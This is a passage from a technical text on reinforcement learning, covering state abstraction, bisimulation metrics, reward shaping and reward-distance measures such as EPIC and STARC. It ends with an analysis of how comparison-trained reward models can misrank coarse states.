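for cells that the agent never reached in training. After 1,000 steps, it is 1% with 11 cells and 50% with 1,001. Merging too much brings back the approximation error, so the bound first falls and then rises as $N$ grows. This calculation assumes that the shares of time spent in each cell are random, with every possible division equally likely. In a real task the dynamics determine those shares, so the curve is a guide to the trade-off and not a way to choose $N$. The bound also concerns only the return of the learned policy, averaged over the test's starting states.

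### Bisimulation metrics

A fixed tolerance for transitions treats all cells as equally different from one another. Suppose $s_1$ leads to $u_1$, which gives a reward of 0.50 and ends the task, and $s_2$ leads to $u_2$, which gives a reward of 0.51 and ends the task. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are in separate cells, the transition probabilities of $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ by a total of 2, the maximum, although it hardly matters whether the agent starts from $s_1$ or $s_2$.

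Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in their 2004 paper *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between states that takes account of where each transition leads. With the weights that they suggest for discounted problems, it satisfies

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[ (1-\gamma)\,|R(s,a) - R(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T(s,a,\cdot),\, T(s',a,\cdot)\big) \Big].$$

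$W_d$ is the Kantorovich distance between two probability distributions, which is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition of $d$ is recursive, since two states are close if their rewards are close and they lead to states that are close. To compute $d$, we set all distances to zero and apply the formula repeatedly. After $n$ rounds, the error is at most $\gamma^n$. Distances run from 0 to 1 and are 0 exactly when two states are bisimilar.

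The distance limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ:

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le \frac{d(s,s')}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof follows the recursion. If the bound holds for the next states, moving a unit of probability from $x$ to $y$ changes the expected future value by at most $d(x,y)/(1-\gamma)$. The expected future values therefore differ by at most $W_d/(1-\gamma)$, and adding the difference in rewards gives the bound one step earlier. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the distance between $u_1$ and $u_2$ is 0.0005, and between $s_1$ and $s_2$ it is 0.000475. The values of $s_1$ and $s_2$ can therefore differ by at most 0.0095, and they differ by exactly that amount.

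If the distance between two states is small, their values are nearly equal, but the inequality doesn't determine which state ranks higher. States with equal values can also be far apart. For example, with $\gamma = 0.5$, a state that gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task has the same value, 0.5, as a state that gives no reward but leads to a final reward of 1 on the next step. Their distance is 0.5, so the bound allows their values to differ by as much as 1.

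The metric can order other states when the values of some reference states are known. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the reference states $x$ and $y$ are worth 6 and 4. Any state within 0.05 of $x$ is worth at least 5.5, and any state within 0.05 of $y$ is worth at most 4.5, so every state in the first group is better than every state in the second.

If the states in each cell are within $r$ of one another in the metric, their optimal action values differ by at most $r/(1-\gamma)$, so the $Q^*$-similarity results apply with $\varepsilon = r/(1-\gamma)$. The margin for states and actions is then $2r/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the value loss is at most $2r/(1-\gamma)^3$.

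Ferns and colleagues tested their bounds on a grid of 25 squares with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their bound on the error in optimal values used the average distance between states within each merged group, and it was much tighter than one based only on the group's radius. It loosened as the discount factor rose, though it followed the shape of the true error. The distances were slow to compute. A cruder metric, which treats all states that are not bisimilar as equally far apart, took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the time, but at high discount factors using it led abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them.

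Researchers have since extended the metric to pairs of states from different MDPs. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses it to bound the loss from reusing one MDP's policy in another. The bound held in all 100 trials on randomly generated MDPs (Garnet MDPs) with 20 states and 5 actions, whereas an earlier measure of the distance between MDPs failed to bound the loss.

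### Matching actions with different names

The criteria so far compare what the same action does in two states. But in a symmetrical grid, going east from one square may be just like going north from another. In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto allow such states to share a cell by mapping actions to abstract actions separately in each state. In their example, east succeeds with probability 0.9 and north with probability 0.8, and a failed move leaves the agent where it is. Averaging the two with equal weights gives the abstract action a success probability of 0.85.

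Their bound on value loss, which they derive from Whitt's work of 1978, is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_r\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right).$$

Here $K_r$ is the largest difference between a true reward and its abstract counterpart, $K_p$ is the largest total difference between true and abstract transitions, and $\delta_r$ is the range of the abstract rewards. When that range is 1, the formula is the same as $2D$, except that it measures errors from the average instead of between pairs of states. In the example, $K_p$ is $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$. With exact rewards and a reward range of 1, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 2 at $\gamma = 0.5$, but the bound rises to 9 out of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the agent gives future rewards more weight.

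A coarse reward model also needs the action translation. In the earlier pair of states where actions $a$ and $b$ swap rewards of 1 and 0, a model that receives only the cell and the original action name averages the rewards to 0.5 for each action if the states have equal weights. With translated actions, it can output the correct rewards of 1 and 0.

Taylor, Precup and Panangaden build the translation between actions into a metric in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*. They match each action in either state to the closest action in the other, and define the distance between the states as the largest distance between matched actions. This distance never exceeds the ordinary bisimulation distance and still bounds the difference in $V^*$. They tested it on a cross-shaped environment with a reward at the centre and four arms of six squares each. As they relaxed the tolerance,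 the number of groups of squares quickly fell from 25 to about 6 or 7, close to the natural grouping of one for the centre and one for each distance from it. The ordinary metric tends to merge neighbouring squares first, although neighbours can behave quite differently.

Taylor and colleagues also state that merging by their metric keeps the abstract value of every lifted policy close to its true value. This claim is false as stated, though if true it would give a margin guarantee for policies. Suppose that in both $u_1$ and $u_2$, action $a$ gives reward 1, action $b$ gives reward 0, and either action ends the task. State $s_1$ leads to $u_1$ and state $s_2$ leads to $u_2$. States $s_1$ and $s_2$ share a cell, while $u_1$ and $u_2$ each have their own. Every distance within a cell is zero, so the theorem implies that all abstract values are exact. But a policy that takes $a$ in $u_1$ and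 $b$ in $u_2$ has value $\gamma$ from $s_1$ and 0 from $s_2$, while its abstract value with equal weights is $\gamma/2$.

The proof assumes that states a short distance apart have similar values. This holds for optimal values but can fail for an arbitrary policy, which can behave well in one state and badly in a nearby one. The bound $D$ avoids this error because it counts $u_1$ and $u_2$ as different destinations, which makes $\varepsilon_P$ equal to 2. A bisimulation metric permits more merging than a limit on $\varepsilon_P$ does, but it protects the ranking of states and actions only under optimal play.

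Defining the distance for a particular policy alone can recover a guarantee for that policy. *MICo* (2021) does this and tests its metric on Garnet MDPs with 100 random policies each. On average, the distance was an upper bound on the difference in value between states, and it was tighter than the bounds from two rival metrics. But each policy has its own distances, so a grouping of states that suits one policy may not suit the policy it has to be compared with.

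### The gap between the best action and the rest

All these bounds allow for a mistake at every step, and the lifted policy is often much better than they guarantee. Ravindran and Barto point out that it can be optimal, because a policy that picks the top-valued action depends only on the order of the values. The action gap, which is the difference in $Q^*$ between the best action in a state and the next best, determines how much error the policy can tolerate. By the $2\delta$ lemma, a planner whose action values are all within $\delta$ of the truth makes no mistakes if the action gap exceeds $2\delta$ in every state.

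This produces a threshold, so a slight improvement in accuracy can cause a large improvement in return. If the action gap is 0.3 everywhere and $\gamma = 0.95$, a planner with errors of 0.16 could choose wrongly at every step and lose $0.3/0.05 = 6$, while one with errors of 0.14 always chooses correctly and loses nothing.

*On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* compares two ways of turning an abstract policy into a policy for the ground states, which it calls naive and smart refinement. Smart refinement has the strictly better regret guarantee, and the paper reports that this leads to significantly better performance on Garnet MDPs. It uses the action gap to explain its experimental results. The paper also describes its regret bounds as the first for approximate bisimulation. This claim depends on its distinction between bisimulation and model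 irrelevance, because Even-Dar and Mansour's bound already covers approximate bisimulation under the usual definition.

One-step lookahead, the method in Van Roy's analysis, is a better way of lifting because it uses the true immediate rewards and transitions. Errors in the abstract values enter one step later, so the bound on value loss falls from $2D$ to $2\gamma D$, or from 4.2 to about 4.0 with $D = 2.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. The improvement in practice can be far greater if lookahead brings the errors below half the action gap in many states.

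A large action gap does not guarantee that the inferior actions are ranked correctly. In the example with a gap of 0.3 and errors of 0.14, the planner always finds the best action, but in every state it can misrank two inferior actions whose values differ by 0.1.

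## Optimising a coarse reward model in the full environment

An optimiser that uses the true transitions can lose value only through errors in the reward model. The transition-error terms that dominated the bounds for abstract planning disappear, and the policy can choose different actions in states that the abstraction merges.

### How reward errors add up

Suppose the coarse reward $\hat R$ differs from the true reward $R$ by at most $\delta$ for every state and action. Along any trajectory, step $t$ adds an error of at most $\gamma^t\delta$ to the return, so the whole return shifts by at most

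$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

A policy's expected return is an average over trajectories, so it shifts by no more than the largest shift in any trajectory's return. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves this for policies and then compares pairs of them, as in the $2\delta$ lemma. The same limit holds for $V^*$ and $Q^*$, because the maximum of several numbers shifts by no more than the number that shifts most.

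The margin guarantee is therefore $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ for trajectories, policies, states and actions, and the value loss is at most the same amount. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, this bound is 0.4, out of a maximum possible value of 20. Abstract planning with tolerances of 0.01 for rewards and total transitions had a margin of 4.2, of which 3.8 came from transitions. The new margin also applies to policies that act differently in merged states, which could not be ranked in the abstract MDP.

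The bound is nearly tight. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms that give rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 at every step forever, and both rooms are in a cell with a coarse reward of 0.5. The rooms tie under the coarse reward, so the optimiser may enter the worse one and lose $0.95 \times 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.38$.

The guarantee is useless when merged states have very different rewards. In the first section's example, optimising in the full environment lost 0.6 because two merged states had rewards of 1 and 0. In that example, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5, so the margin is 2, which is also the highest possible return.

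An error in the reward model affects the return only when the agent collects the affected reward. The coarse reward for unloading in the warehouse is wrong by 0.2, which could shift a return by 0.4 if the robot unloaded at every step. But the best policy unloads only at every third step, so its score from the dock with a charged battery is too low by $0.2 \times 8/7 \approx 0.229$.

### Changes that leave the order of policies alone

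Some reward errors are harmless whatever their size. To describe them, we let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depend on the next state as well.

The simplest change to a reward that preserves the ranking of policies is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. In the warehouse, a robot that starts at the dock with a charged battery never returns there with a low one. In every state it can reach, the coarse reward is exactly 0.8 times the true reward, so the coarse reward ranks all policies from that start correctly.

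Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, moves rewards earlier or later. We choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose a robot picks up a parcel and earns 1 for delivering it on the next step, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Let $\Phi$ be 1 while the robot holds a parcel and 0 otherwise. With shaping, picking up the parcel earns 0.5 and delivering it earns $1 - 1 = 0$, so the total discounted return is still 0.5. The robot gains nothing by picking up the parcel and putting it down again, because putting it down on the next step earns $-1$, which is discounted to $-0.5$ and cancels the 0.5.

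The same cancellation happens on every trajectory. The term $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from one step cancels the discounted $-\Phi(s')$ from the next, and over an infinite trajectory only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. (If the task ends, we set the potential of the final state to zero.) Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same constant. Adding a constant $c$ to all rewards is a special case, with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere.

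Redistribution over next states changes how an action's reward depends on the next state, but not the expected reward. If an action leads to each of two states with probability ½, the reward can be 1 for reaching the first and 0 for reaching the second, or 0.5 for reaching either. Every policy has the same expected return either way. Redistribution also allows any reward on a transition that never occurs.

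*STARC* restates a theorem of Skalse and Abate that two reward functions order all policies, including randomised ones, the same way if and only if some combination of these three changes (scaling, shaping and redistribution) turns one into the other. The theorem applies to a fixed environment in which every state is reachable.

The other rankings are less robust.

| Change | Policies | Complete trajectories from one start | States by $V^*$ | Actions in one state by $Q^*$ |
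|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Potential shaping | kept | kept | can change | kept |
| Redistribution | kept | can change | kept | kept |

Potential-based shaping can erase the ranking of states. If the potential is $V^*$, the expected shaped reward is $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Every state then has an optimal value of zero, so all states tie, although shaping does not change the order of policies.

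Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this reward in a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms. With the original reward, a Q-learning agent took 20,570 episodes to reach 95% of the best expected reward. With the shaped reward it took 15, although shaping changed the rewards throughout the grid. (The shaped reward needs $V^*$, so the designer must already have solved the task.) Devidze also tried a handcrafted reward that changed only five squares, giving 1 for a best action and −1 for any other. With this reward, the agent never reached 75% of the best expected reward. The damage therefore depends little on how many rewards are altered, and mainly on whether the new reward can be obtained from the old one by the three order-preserving changes.

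### Which coarse rewards keep the order

Since only expected rewards matter for policies, we can absorb redistribution into $R(s,a)$. A coarse reward $\hat R$ then preserves the full order of policies if and only if there are a number $k > 0$ and a potential $\Phi$ such that, for every state and action,

$$\hat R(s,a) = k R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The true reward can vary within a cell, as long as the potential cancels the variation. In the earlier example with $s_1$, $s_2$ and $u$, the averaged reward led the optimiser to a worse choice. Moving the later reward of 1 earlier by one step gives both merged states a reward of 0.9, and the resulting coarse reward ranks every policy correctly. The cells therefore permit a correct coarse reward, and the error came from the averaging.

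In the warehouse, no coarse reward works if the robot starts at the dock with a low battery, from which it can reach all four states. Let $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ be the potentials of the dock with a charged battery and with a low battery. Unloading leads to the same place from both, so equal rewards for unloading require $\Phi_1 - \Phi_2 = 0.4k$. Charging leads to the dock with a charged battery from both, so equal rewards for charging require $\Phi_1 = \Phi_2$. No positive $k$ satisfies both equations.

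A count of free numbers shows how much merging is possible in general. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ expected rewards. Shaping accounts for $|S|$ of them, so *STARC* represents rewards in a space of $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions in which only scaling is left to remove. A coarse reward on $n$ cells has $n|A|$ free numbers, and one of these merely adds a constant to every reward. So in a problem without special structure, a coarse reward that keeps the order of policies usually exists if

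$$n|A| - 1 \ge |S|(|A|-1).$$

With 100 states, 4 actions and 75 or fewer cells, a true reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of having an order-preserving coarse version. Fewer than 76 cells can be enough if the reward has structure, such as equal rewards in the merged states. Even with 76 cells, finding the right coarse reward requires knowing the true rewards and transitions, and averaging the rewards in each cell will not generally find it.

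### Reversals are hard to avoid

A designer might accept some ties as long as the coarse reward reversed no pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues' 2022 theorem on reward hacking shows that allowing ties doesn't help when all policies are compared, because a coarse reward that fails the condition above reverses some pair unless one of the two rewards ties every policy.

Such a reversal can be very hard to detect, as it is from the low-battery start in the warehouse. The deterministic policies have only five different returns from that start.

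| What the robot does | True return | Return under the coarse reward |
|---|---|---|
| unloads at once, then recharges and keeps delivering | 0.743 | 0.914 |
| unloads at once and never again | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| charges first, then keeps delivering | 0.571 | 0.457 |
| charges first, then unloads once | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| never unloads | 0 | 0 |

The two columns have the same order, so testing every deterministic policy would reveal no mistake. But the coarse reward misranks a robot that chooses at random at the start, either unloading at once and never again, with probability 0.6, or charging forever. This robot has a true return of 0.36 and a coarse return of 0.48. The coarse reward ranks it above the robot that charges first and then keeps delivering, which has a true return of 0.571 and a coarse return of 0.457.

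Across all policies from this start, the largest true difference that the coarse reward fails to rank correctly is $8/35 \approx 0.229$, which is well below the general margin of 0.8 for $\delta = 0.2$.

Geometry explains why reversals are so common. Each policy has a list of the expected discounted number of times it makes each transition. Its return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of such lists, and policies farther along that direction have higher returns. If two reward functions define different directions within the set of achievable lists, a small change in policy can raise one return while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires only a set of policies with room for such changes, even if the set is tiny.

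Replacing a smooth reward with a coarse one that has only a few levels can reverse the order of some policies, even when the coarse reward looks like a natural simplification. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which a smooth bell-shaped reward and a step function, which is constant over each of several intervals, put some policies in opposite orders.

Because exact agreement is so rare, it is more useful to measure how far two rewards disagree.

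### The EPIC distance

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) wanted to compare rewards without training a policy on each. They point out that while the best outcome is reachable, a trained agent's behaviour may not reveal that its reward misranks inferior outcomes.

Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes potential shaping. For a chosen distribution over states and actions, it replaces each reward with

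$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random draws. If we raise the potential of a state, the changes to the first term and to the average cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a "coverage distribution" of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so positive scaling has no effect either.

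Let $\pi$ be optimal for the true reward $R$ and $\hat\pi$ optimal for the learned reward $\hat R$. For finite problems, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The constant $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, the probability of each transition under either optimal policy is at most $K$ times its probability in the coverage distribution. The bound concerns only these two policies, so it is a near-optimality guarantee.

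The bound's constants are large. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of size 1 and the best case of $K = 1$, the bound falls below 20 only if the distance is below $1/16$, which requires a correlation above 0.992. With a uniform coverage distribution, $K = |S|^2|A|$ always works. For 10 states and 2 actions, this gives $K = 200$ and raises the required correlation to about 0.9999998.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues later extended the result to all pairs of policies. If $\hat R$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

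$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \le U\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

for some constant $U$ that does not depend on the transitions or the starting state. So EPIC has a margin guarantee too. Its weakness is the unit of measurement, because $\lVert R\rVert_2$ can be huge when the difference between the best and worst policies is tiny.

The first counterexample uses this by taking two rewards that order all policies in opposite ways, shrinking both, and adding large redistributions that make them look alike. For instance, both could assign 100 to a transition that never happens and differ by a few hundredths, with opposite signs, on transitions that do. The two rewards are then almost perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance between them is close to zero, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

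The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be positive when they rank policies identically in every environment. For example, suppose only action $a$ in state $s_1$ earns a non-zero reward. One reward pays 1 if the agent stays in $s_1$ and 0.1 if it moves to $s_2$, and the other swaps these amounts. In any environment, both rank policies by how often they take $a$ in $s_1$, or rank them all equally if $a$ never leads to either state.

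Still, Gleave and colleagues have a reason to include impossible transitions in EPIC, since these may become possible when the agent is deployed in another environment. Their bound holds when the transition dynamics change, whereas the stronger guarantee below applies to one environment at a time.

### STARC and the size of a misranking

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove redistribution as well as shaping. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy $\pi$, compute its values $V^\pi$ under $R$, and replace the reward with

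$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

The next step divides $c(R)$ by a measure of its size, unless $c(R)$ is zero everywhere. The distance between two rewards is the distance between their results after this step. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

*STARC* defines two properties that a distance $d$ can have. Write $J_1$ for a policy's expected return under $R_1$, and $\Delta_1$ for the difference between the best and worst such returns. The distance is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, whenever $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

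$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\Delta_1\, d(R_1,R_2).$$

Like the distances of Skalse and Abate, a sound distance therefore gives a margin guarantee, and the margin is the right-hand side.

Completeness is the converse. There must be a constant $L > 0$ such that, for all $R_1$ and $R_2$, some pair of policies has a true gap of at least

$$L\,\Delta_1\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

in favour of $\pi_1$ under $R_1$, although $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high.

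The distance must also be zero if all policies have equal value under each reward. Soundness ensures that no policies are seriously misranked when the distance is small, and completeness ensures that some are when it is large.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has both properties and that EPIC has neither. They also criticise the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) of Wulfe and colleagues, which uses the environment's transitions but can still depend on the rewards of impossible ones. For example, all policies have the same value in a loop of three states where the agent's actions have no effect and every possible transition has zero reward, yet changing the rewards of impossible transitions makes the DARD distance positive.

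Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. These constants depend on the environment, and the theorems prove that they exist but do not give general values for them.

For one choice of distance, $U$ follows from the first bound in this section. We divide each $c(R)$ by the difference between its best and worst policy returns, so that returns span exactly 1, and let $d$ be the largest remaining difference between the two rewards at any state and action. Each policy's rescaled return then differs by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$ between the two rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Comparing two policies can incur this error twice, so $U = 2/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, $U$ is 40, so a distance of 0.001 guarantees the order of any two policies whose returns differ by more than 4% of the full range. This bound is tighter than the one for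 raw reward errors whenever most of the error is scaling or shaping.

In experiments, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how well each distance predicted the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance, or 0.873 with a different norm. They measured the loss only for optimal policies, so the results support STARC as a predictor of near-optimality, but only the proof supports its advantage in ranking other policies.

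Estimating the distance in a large environment is also difficult. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the researchers compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The correct distance is 0, but sampling noise produced an estimate of 0.90. The other estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The estimates are in the expected order, so they could help someone choose among candidate rewards, but they are too inaccurate to use in the margin guarantee.

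### Designing a reward on abstract states

Devidze's EXPRD (explicable reward design) creates a new reward that helps an agent learn faster than the original does. The designer wants the new reward to be non-zero in only a few states, so that people can understand it, and to indicate good actions early. EXPRD searches for the most informative reward that meets these limits. It also requires every policy that is optimal under the new reward to be optimal under the original.

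For large problems, Devidze combines this with state abstraction in three steps:

1. Build an abstract MDP with equal weights on the ground states in each cell.
2. Run EXPRD on it to obtain a reward for each cell and action.
3. Give every ground state the reward of its cell, and let the agent learn in the original environment.

The second step preserves the optimal policies of the abstract MDP. But the agent in the third step learns with the true transitions, and the designed reward could have different optimal policies under those transitions. Devidze's theorem therefore needs two conditions.

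One is that merged states have similar models. Their original rewards may differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$ and their transitions to cells by at most $\varepsilon_T$ in total. The other limits how much information about transitions the abstraction destroys. If we know only the probability of reaching each cell, we can reconstruct ground transitions by spreading that probability evenly over the states in the cell. For every state and action, the total difference between the true and reconstructed transitions must be at most

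$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2\,g}{2\gamma R_{\max}},$$

where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $g$ is the smallest gap in the abstract MDP between the value of a best action and that of an inferior one.

The proof uses $g$ as a safety margin. With the reconstructed transitions, merged states behave identically under the designed reward, so its optimal policies are those of the abstract MDP, and any other deterministic policy loses at least $g$ in some state. Replacing the reconstructed transitions with the true ones shifts values by too little to close that gap. Every policy that is optimal under the designed reward in the real environment is therefore a lifted optimal policy of the abstract MDP, and its value loss under the original reward is at most

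$$\frac{2\varepsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The second term in Devidze's printed bound is half of what the steps of the proof give. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and both tolerances at 0.01, the bound is 84, although two returns can differ by at most 40. The previous section's bound for merging similar models applies to the same lifted policies and gives 8 when rewards range from −1 to 1.

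The condition on reconstructed transitions is harder to meet. The gap $g$ cannot exceed $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the permitted difference is at most $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.053 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Suppose an action always leads to one state in a cell of two or more states. The reconstruction gives that state a probability of at most ½, so the total difference is at least 1. When $\gamma$ is above ½, the condition therefore fails in any deterministic environment where the agent can enter such a cell.

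It also fails in Devidze's own test of the method. The agent moves along a line, picks up a key near one end and carries it to a goal at the other. The abstraction divides the line into 20 intervals, while the agent learns on a finer grid, which in one version has five positions per interval. The "pick" action leaves the agent where it is with probability at least 0.9, but the reconstruction assigns that position a probability of at most 0.2. The total difference is thus at least 1.4, far above 0.053. With the original reward, the agent failed to learn the task. It learned much faster with the designed rewards, but the theorem does not explain why.

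Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only near-optimal behaviour, because EXPRD does not constrain the order of inferior actions. Suppose three actions end a task with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. EXPRD requires the best action's designed reward to exceed each of the others by at least 0.2, the true gap between the best and second-best actions. One of its measures of informativeness, a hinge loss, also penalises a designed reward that makes an inferior action look closer to the best than it really is. Designed rewards of 1, 0 and 0.2 meet the requirement and incur no penalty, but they reverse the order of the second and third actions.

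## Learning the coarse reward model from comparisons

A least-squares fit to numerical ratings produces the weighted averages that the value-loss theorems assume. But the reward models used to train language models usually learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two outcomes and picks the better one. A model fitted to comparisons can give a cell a score far from its average, and can put two cells in the wrong order.

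### What the fit matches

The standard model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, a rater prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(u(x) - u(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two outcomes of equal value each win half of their comparisons. A value gap of 1 gives the better outcome a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

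Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the fit does not determine a constant added to every score. If the scores are rewards, this constant does not change the ranking of returns in a task that never ends, but it may in a task that can end. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$, one path gives a reward of 1 and ends, and another gives 0.4 twice and ends. Their returns are 1 and 0.6, but adding 1 to every reward changes them to 2 and 2.1.

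Now suppose that the rater sees the ground outcomes and the model receives only their cells. An outcome from cell $c$ beats an outcome from cell $d$ in a share of comparisons

$$p(c,d) = \sum_{x \in c}\sum_{y \in d} \omega(x)\,\omega(y)\,\sigma\big(u(x)-u(y)\big).$$

With unlimited data, and every pair of cells compared equally often, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives one condition for each cell:

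$$\sum_{d \ne c} \sigma\big(w(c)-w(d)\big) = \sum_{d \ne c} p(c,d).$$

The fitted scores predict the right number of wins for every cell. With two cells, the first score minus the second is the log-odds $\ln\big[p/(1-p)\big]$, where $p$ is the probability that the first cell wins. So the fit averages win probabilities, whereas least squares averages values.

The Bradley–Terry model is therefore usually wrong for cells, even if it describes every rater perfectly, because averaging $\sigma$ over several gaps generally gives a different result from applying $\sigma$ to the average gap. Skalse and Abate study whether such an error, even a slight one, in the model of behaviour can lead to a badly wrong reward in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

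### A cell that usually wins but is worse on average

Suppose that 90% of the outcomes in cell X are worth 1 and the other 10% are worth −20, while every outcome in cell Y is worth 0. X has a mean of $0.9 - 2 = -1.1$, so least squares ranks it below Y. In comparisons, the good outcomes of X beat Y 73.1% of the time and the bad ones practically never do, so X wins

$$0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.000000002 \approx 0.658$$

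of the time. The fit then scores X above Y by $\ln(0.658/0.342) \approx 0.654$. An optimiser that trusts the scores picks X and loses 1.1 on average.

The size of the bad outcome has almost no effect on the score. If it were worth −5, X would have a mean of 0.4 and a score of 0.657, and at −2,000 the score would be 0.654. Once an outcome loses nearly every comparison, making it worse barely reduces its cell's wins. More careful raters would not help either. If they never made a mistake, X would win 90% of comparisons and score 2.197 above Y.

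### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. Detail lost inside a cell is hidden context when the rater sees the ground state, because the model's input identifies only the cell and not which of its ground states occurred. In the paper's formal model, a rater always prefers the outcome that is better in the given context, and random mistakes count as further hidden context.

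Their main theorem is that the fitted scores rank alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average probability of beating another alternative. This follows because each cell's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If $w(c) > w(d)$, the model gives $c$ a better chance than $d$ against any third cell and a better than even chance against $d$ itself, so it predicts more wins for $c$. Cells with equal scores have equal predicted wins. The scores therefore put the cells in the same order as their actual wins. The theorem also holds if training penalises large scores.

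A three-way example from the same paper shows that Borda count can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Here it is in terms of cells:

| Cell | Values | Mean | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (60%), 0 (40%) | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 3 (90%), 1 (10%) | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

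In each pair, the cell with the higher mean wins most of the comparisons. But B has the highest average win rate and therefore the top score, although its mean is less than half of A's. The learned order of two cells can depend on comparisons with a third, since A would score above B if the data contained no comparisons with C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the scores have the same order as the means. The deviations from the mean must be independent and have the same distribution for every alternative, and small differences between two deviations must have positive probability. For cells, this means that the values must have the same spread and shape in every cell. X and Y violate the condition because only X has a rare disaster. If Y had one too, with values of 2.1 (90%) and −18.9 (10%), its mean would still be 0, but X would win only 29% of comparisons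 and rank below Y. An abstraction gives no reason to expect the spread and shape to match across cells.

A better fitting method cannot solve the problem in general either. They prove that every method that uses only comparisons fails to recover the order of the means in at least one case. Suppose one alternative is always worth 0, and another is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability. If raters make no mistakes, each wins half the time. Each also wins half the time if the second alternative is worth 1 or −3, so no method can tell the two cases apart, even though the second alternative's mean is 1 in the first case and −1 in the other. Raters' mistakes carry some information about the size of a gap, but not always enough. A cell whose outcomes are all worth 0.654 would beat Y exactly as often as X does.

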